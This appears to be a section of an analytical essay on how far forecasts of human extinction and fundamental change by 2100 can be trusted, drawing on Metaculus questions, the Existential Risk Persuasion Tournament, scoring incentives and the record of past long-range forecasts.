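jzima's extinction question stood at 1 per cent in the early copy and was still there in October 2025. If extinction doesn't count as a fundamental change in the human condition, 99 per cent for change and 1 per cent for extinction add up to 100. That leaves no chance at all that people survive and live roughly as they do now. Different crowds answered the two questions, so the medians don't have to fit together as one person's beliefs would. But a reader who accepts both numbers has accepted that conclusion too.

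Another question helps to check whether fear of catastrophe could explain the 99 per cent. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) specified that the fall must happen over no more than five years. The community prediction rose from 25 per cent in early 2021 to 35 per cent in August 2025, when forecasts ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, and was 33 per cent two months later. In October 2024, the same month as the 99 per cent figure, the Metaculus forecast was 30 per cent, with a mean of 36.1 per cent.

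So in October 2024 the chance of no such fall was 70 per cent. Even if every catastrophe brought fundamental change, that would account for only 30 points of a 99 per cent forecast. The other 69 would have to come from the 70 per cent of cases without a catastrophe, so change in those cases would have to be about 98.6 per cent likely (69 ÷ 70). Forecasters who gave 99 per cent must therefore have been almost certain of change even without a catastrophe.

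Metaculus' catastrophe forecasts fit together better than one might expect. Tamay's question belongs to a set called the Ragnarök series, which goes on to ask what would cause a catastrophe and how many people it would kill. In early 2021 the forecasts for five named causes added up to 91 per cent, leaving a plausible 9 per cent for everything else. The route through AI was

0.25 × 0.22 × 0.51 ≈ 0.028

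where the factors are the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that AI causes it, and the chance that such a catastrophe reduces the population by at least 95 per cent. A fall of 95 per cent would still leave hundreds of millions of people alive, so 2.8 per cent is compatible with the 1 per cent for extinction. By August 2025 the last factor had dropped from 51 to 22 per cent.

Forecasts of ordinary statistics provide a different kind of check. In 2022 Metaculus began collecting forecasts, some a hundred years ahead, for series published by Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics. If the median forecast for income per head implies growth of 2 per cent a year, the crowd gives at least even odds that income in 2100 will be no more than 4.2 times today's. It can't consistently be 99 per cent sure of a tenfold rise as well.

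Modest forecasts for each series can be consistent with a confident forecast that something will change. If ten series each have a 37 per cent chance of breaking from their trend, every median forecast will follow the trend. Yet the chance of at least one break is 99 per cent if the breaks are independent, and 37 per cent if they all depend on one cause.

The Industrial Revolution broke the trends in Muehlhauser's six series together, and a change as deep would probably also break many series at once. Someone who expects modest trends but thinks fundamental change is nearly certain must believe either that a break in almost any single series would count as fundamental change, or that the change will come in something the series don't measure.

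### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest organised attempt to forecast catastrophe by 2100 ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate and disease. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions with horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams.

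The organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded other people and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports these medians:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people are left | 1% | 6% |

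Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.1 per cent, while AI experts put it at 12 per cent. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was a more likely cause of catastrophe, at 4 per cent. People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too, so part of the disagreement may have been about how fragile the world is.

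Both groups were far less worried than Metaculus users, although the Metaculus threshold is probably harder to reach. Over five years, roughly 650 million people are born and 300 million die of ordinary causes. If births continued as usual, a catastrophe would have to kill about 14 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people to shrink the population by a tenth in that time. Metaculus users still put the chance of such a decline at 33 per cent, more than three times the superforecasters' figure for a smaller disaster. The tournament's numbers deserve more weight because its participants had money at stake and had to defend their reasons for months.

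The experts are not representative of their fields, however. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter also pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange conclusions.

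Estimates also depended on how the question was asked. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. A staff member thought the effect would be smaller among practised forecasters, but nobody had tested that in the tournament. A 99 per cent forecast of fundamental change may be just as sensitive to the format. People who are happy to enter that figure might hesitate if asked whether the chance of no fundamental change was 1 in 100 or 1 in 5.

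Public answers were also numerically inconsistent. The median respondent expected humans to die out in 2500 and only 9 billion more people to be born before then. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in about 70 years.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The two groups ended the tournament almost as far apart as they had started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners. They suggest that people instead looked for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years.

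Participants who commented on the results gave more ordinary reasons. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were no longer fresh. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, identified only by usernames. Another thought written comments were poorly suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. A third blamed team loyalty and biases on both sides.

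Because of these complaints, the failure to converge is weaker evidence that argument cannot settle the disagreement. But the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group to argue about AI, and its members stayed just as divided. People's views about 2100 seem to depend less on particular facts, which discussion can supply, than on how readily they believe the world can change.

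### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened, as listed in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

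| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results probably favour the experts by roughly 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but the results aren't independent, because a general surge in AI would produce all four. The ratio also applies only to forecasts of how fast AI improves, since an expert who is right about mathematics tests may still be wrong about human extinction.

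On climate technology, forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In this tiny sample, software advanced faster than forecast and heavy equipment more slowly. This gives a forecaster who thinks AGI is likely a reason not to assume that advances in robots, power stations and hospitals will quickly follow.

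The check also included two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't outperform the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

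Both rules predict no transformation before 2100, because steady growth of 2 per cent a year meets none of the draft rule's three conditions for one. They would have been right about most past centuries, but in 1750 both would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution. A record of good forecasts about ordinary years is little help in recognising an exceptional one.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run danger were all close to zero, so the results did not show whose forecasts for the rest of the century to trust either. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

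### Forecasts that nobody will score

Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, discussed how much a forecaster gains from being right about 2100. One gave a 6 per cent chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1 per cent chance that the user will be alive, and perhaps a 15 per cent chance that a surviving user will care. Together, these give a chance of about 1 in 11,000. The 1 per cent may be too low for a 20-year-old, who would be 94 by then, but no reasonable correction makes the reward worth much effort today.

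For extinction, the reward also points in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is p and enters q. Only survivors can receive a score, so under the logarithmic rule the expected score is

(1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q is zero, whatever p is. A forecaster who cared only about points would enter the lowest number the site allows, even if they thought extinction was likely.

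A question about fundamental change has a milder version of the same fault. Points earned on a website in the 2020s will probably matter less if the human condition has changed fundamentally, so a selfish forecaster should lean towards no. That incentive would lower forecasts, so it can't explain a median of 99 per cent. The more likely problem is that people have no reason to be careful and use the question to state their general outlook.

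Real money doesn't solve this. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a dollar payable in 2100 is worth about 12 cents now. If a market priced a yes share at 99 cents, a buyer who was certain of yes would have to wait 73 years to earn one cent.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose paying people for predictions that can be checked now. In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. For the question about 2100, both teams would study the criteria and the evidence, and the organisers could score their predictions within days.

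The reasoning is that neither team can see the other's work, so each can best predict what careful people will conclude by working out the answer carefully itself. This holds only if everyone expects everyone else to make the effort. If each team assumes the other will lazily enter 50 per cent, 50 per cent becomes the winning answer. Organisers therefore have to prevent collusion and choose participants who have already shown they take forecasting seriously.

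Karger and colleagues say that scores for predicting other forecasters' answers correlate closely with ordinary accuracy, at least over short periods. An experiment published in 2021 found that people rewarded through reciprocal scoring, which is based on how well they predict other forecasters, were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. Both findings come from questions that are resolved soon, and using the method for 2100 assumes that it works as well over long periods.

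In the persuasion tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that lower estimates are more accurate. But people may also assume that others think as they do, in which case anyone whose own view is near the middle will predict the middle well, whether or not that view is accurate.

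Reciprocal scoring also preserves shared mistakes. If nearly everyone reads "fundamentally" loosely, a forecaster who reads it strictly scores better by giving the answer that fits the loose reading. The method is useful for getting people to work harder on a clear question, but it doesn't fix vague wording.

### Nearer questions that bear on 2100

Organisers can ask about events in the next few years that would shift the long-range forecast, rather than wait until 2100. Karger and colleagues want each indicator to be strongly related to the final outcome but only weakly related to the other indicators, so that each answer adds information. Their example is a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by 2040, with three early signs that experts had picked in 2015.

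As an invented example, take a forecaster who gives fundamental change 38 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that robots will be doing a tenth of the world's building work by 2035. If that happened, the forecaster would raise 38 per cent to 75. The forecast if it doesn't happen then follows from arithmetic:

(0.38 − 0.2 × 0.75) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.29

Writing this down commits the forecaster to revising the forecast up or down. If the robots have not arrived by 2035 and the forecast is still 38 per cent, either something else has raised it or the forecaster never believed in the indicator. But only the 20 per cent can be scored in 2035, because the 75 per cent will still be a judgement about a distant year.

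A good indicator is also hard to find. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes of most of them will support both sides about equally and leave their disagreement about 2100 unresolved.

Conditional trees can help forecasters find informative questions. To build one, experts name an event that would change their minds, then suppose it has happened and say what would change their minds further. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their forecasts of extinction from AI. The tree questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

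That is a large improvement, but "informative" here means that eight people expected to change their minds. No one yet knows whether they will, or whether the change will bring them closer to the truth. For the question about fundamental change, useful branches would cover how quickly robots take over physical work and who receives the income.

### How long-range forecasts have done

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasts about how accurately people can forecast ten years or more ahead. Most old forecasts are too vague to judge, and the facts needed to check the clear ones may be missing. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and hardly any studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing would change. That comparison matters because a forecast can be correct without showing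 skill, as was a forecast that France would still exist in 2000.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's scores show how much depends on the judge. He rated 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2019 thought only about a quarter were right or nearly right. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored several well-known futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. The assessments didn't cover exactly the same predictions, but much of the difference comes from how generously the judges read them.

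A more orderly test used a list of one hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely to arrive by 2000. In 2002, Richard Albright asked a panel to judge them. Fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications had. "Very likely" should mean well over half, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about most fields. They did best in computers and communications, where progress followed a steady trend, but the persuasion tournament's forecasters underestimated AI, so even forecasts in such fields aren't dependable.

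Philip Tetlock and colleagues had better data, because their experts gave probabilities and the questions had clear answers. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. The results, published in 2023, showed that the specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

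This is the best evidence that forecasters can have some skill 25 years ahead. They did much better than in Tetlock's earlier research, in which experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years out. But for the newer study, he and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. A country that wants a nuclear bomb usually spends years building reactors and enrichment plants, which specialists can observe. Karger and colleagues are more cautious about existential risk, and say their methods may improve forecasts only one to five years ahead.

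The question about 2100 looks three times as far ahead as Tetlock's longest forecasts, and nobody has a list of past cases of this kind of event with known warning signs. An AI expert has something like the nuclear specialist's advantage in watching laboratories and chip factories, but no one has yet shown that this advantage helps in forecasting how most people will live 73 years from now.
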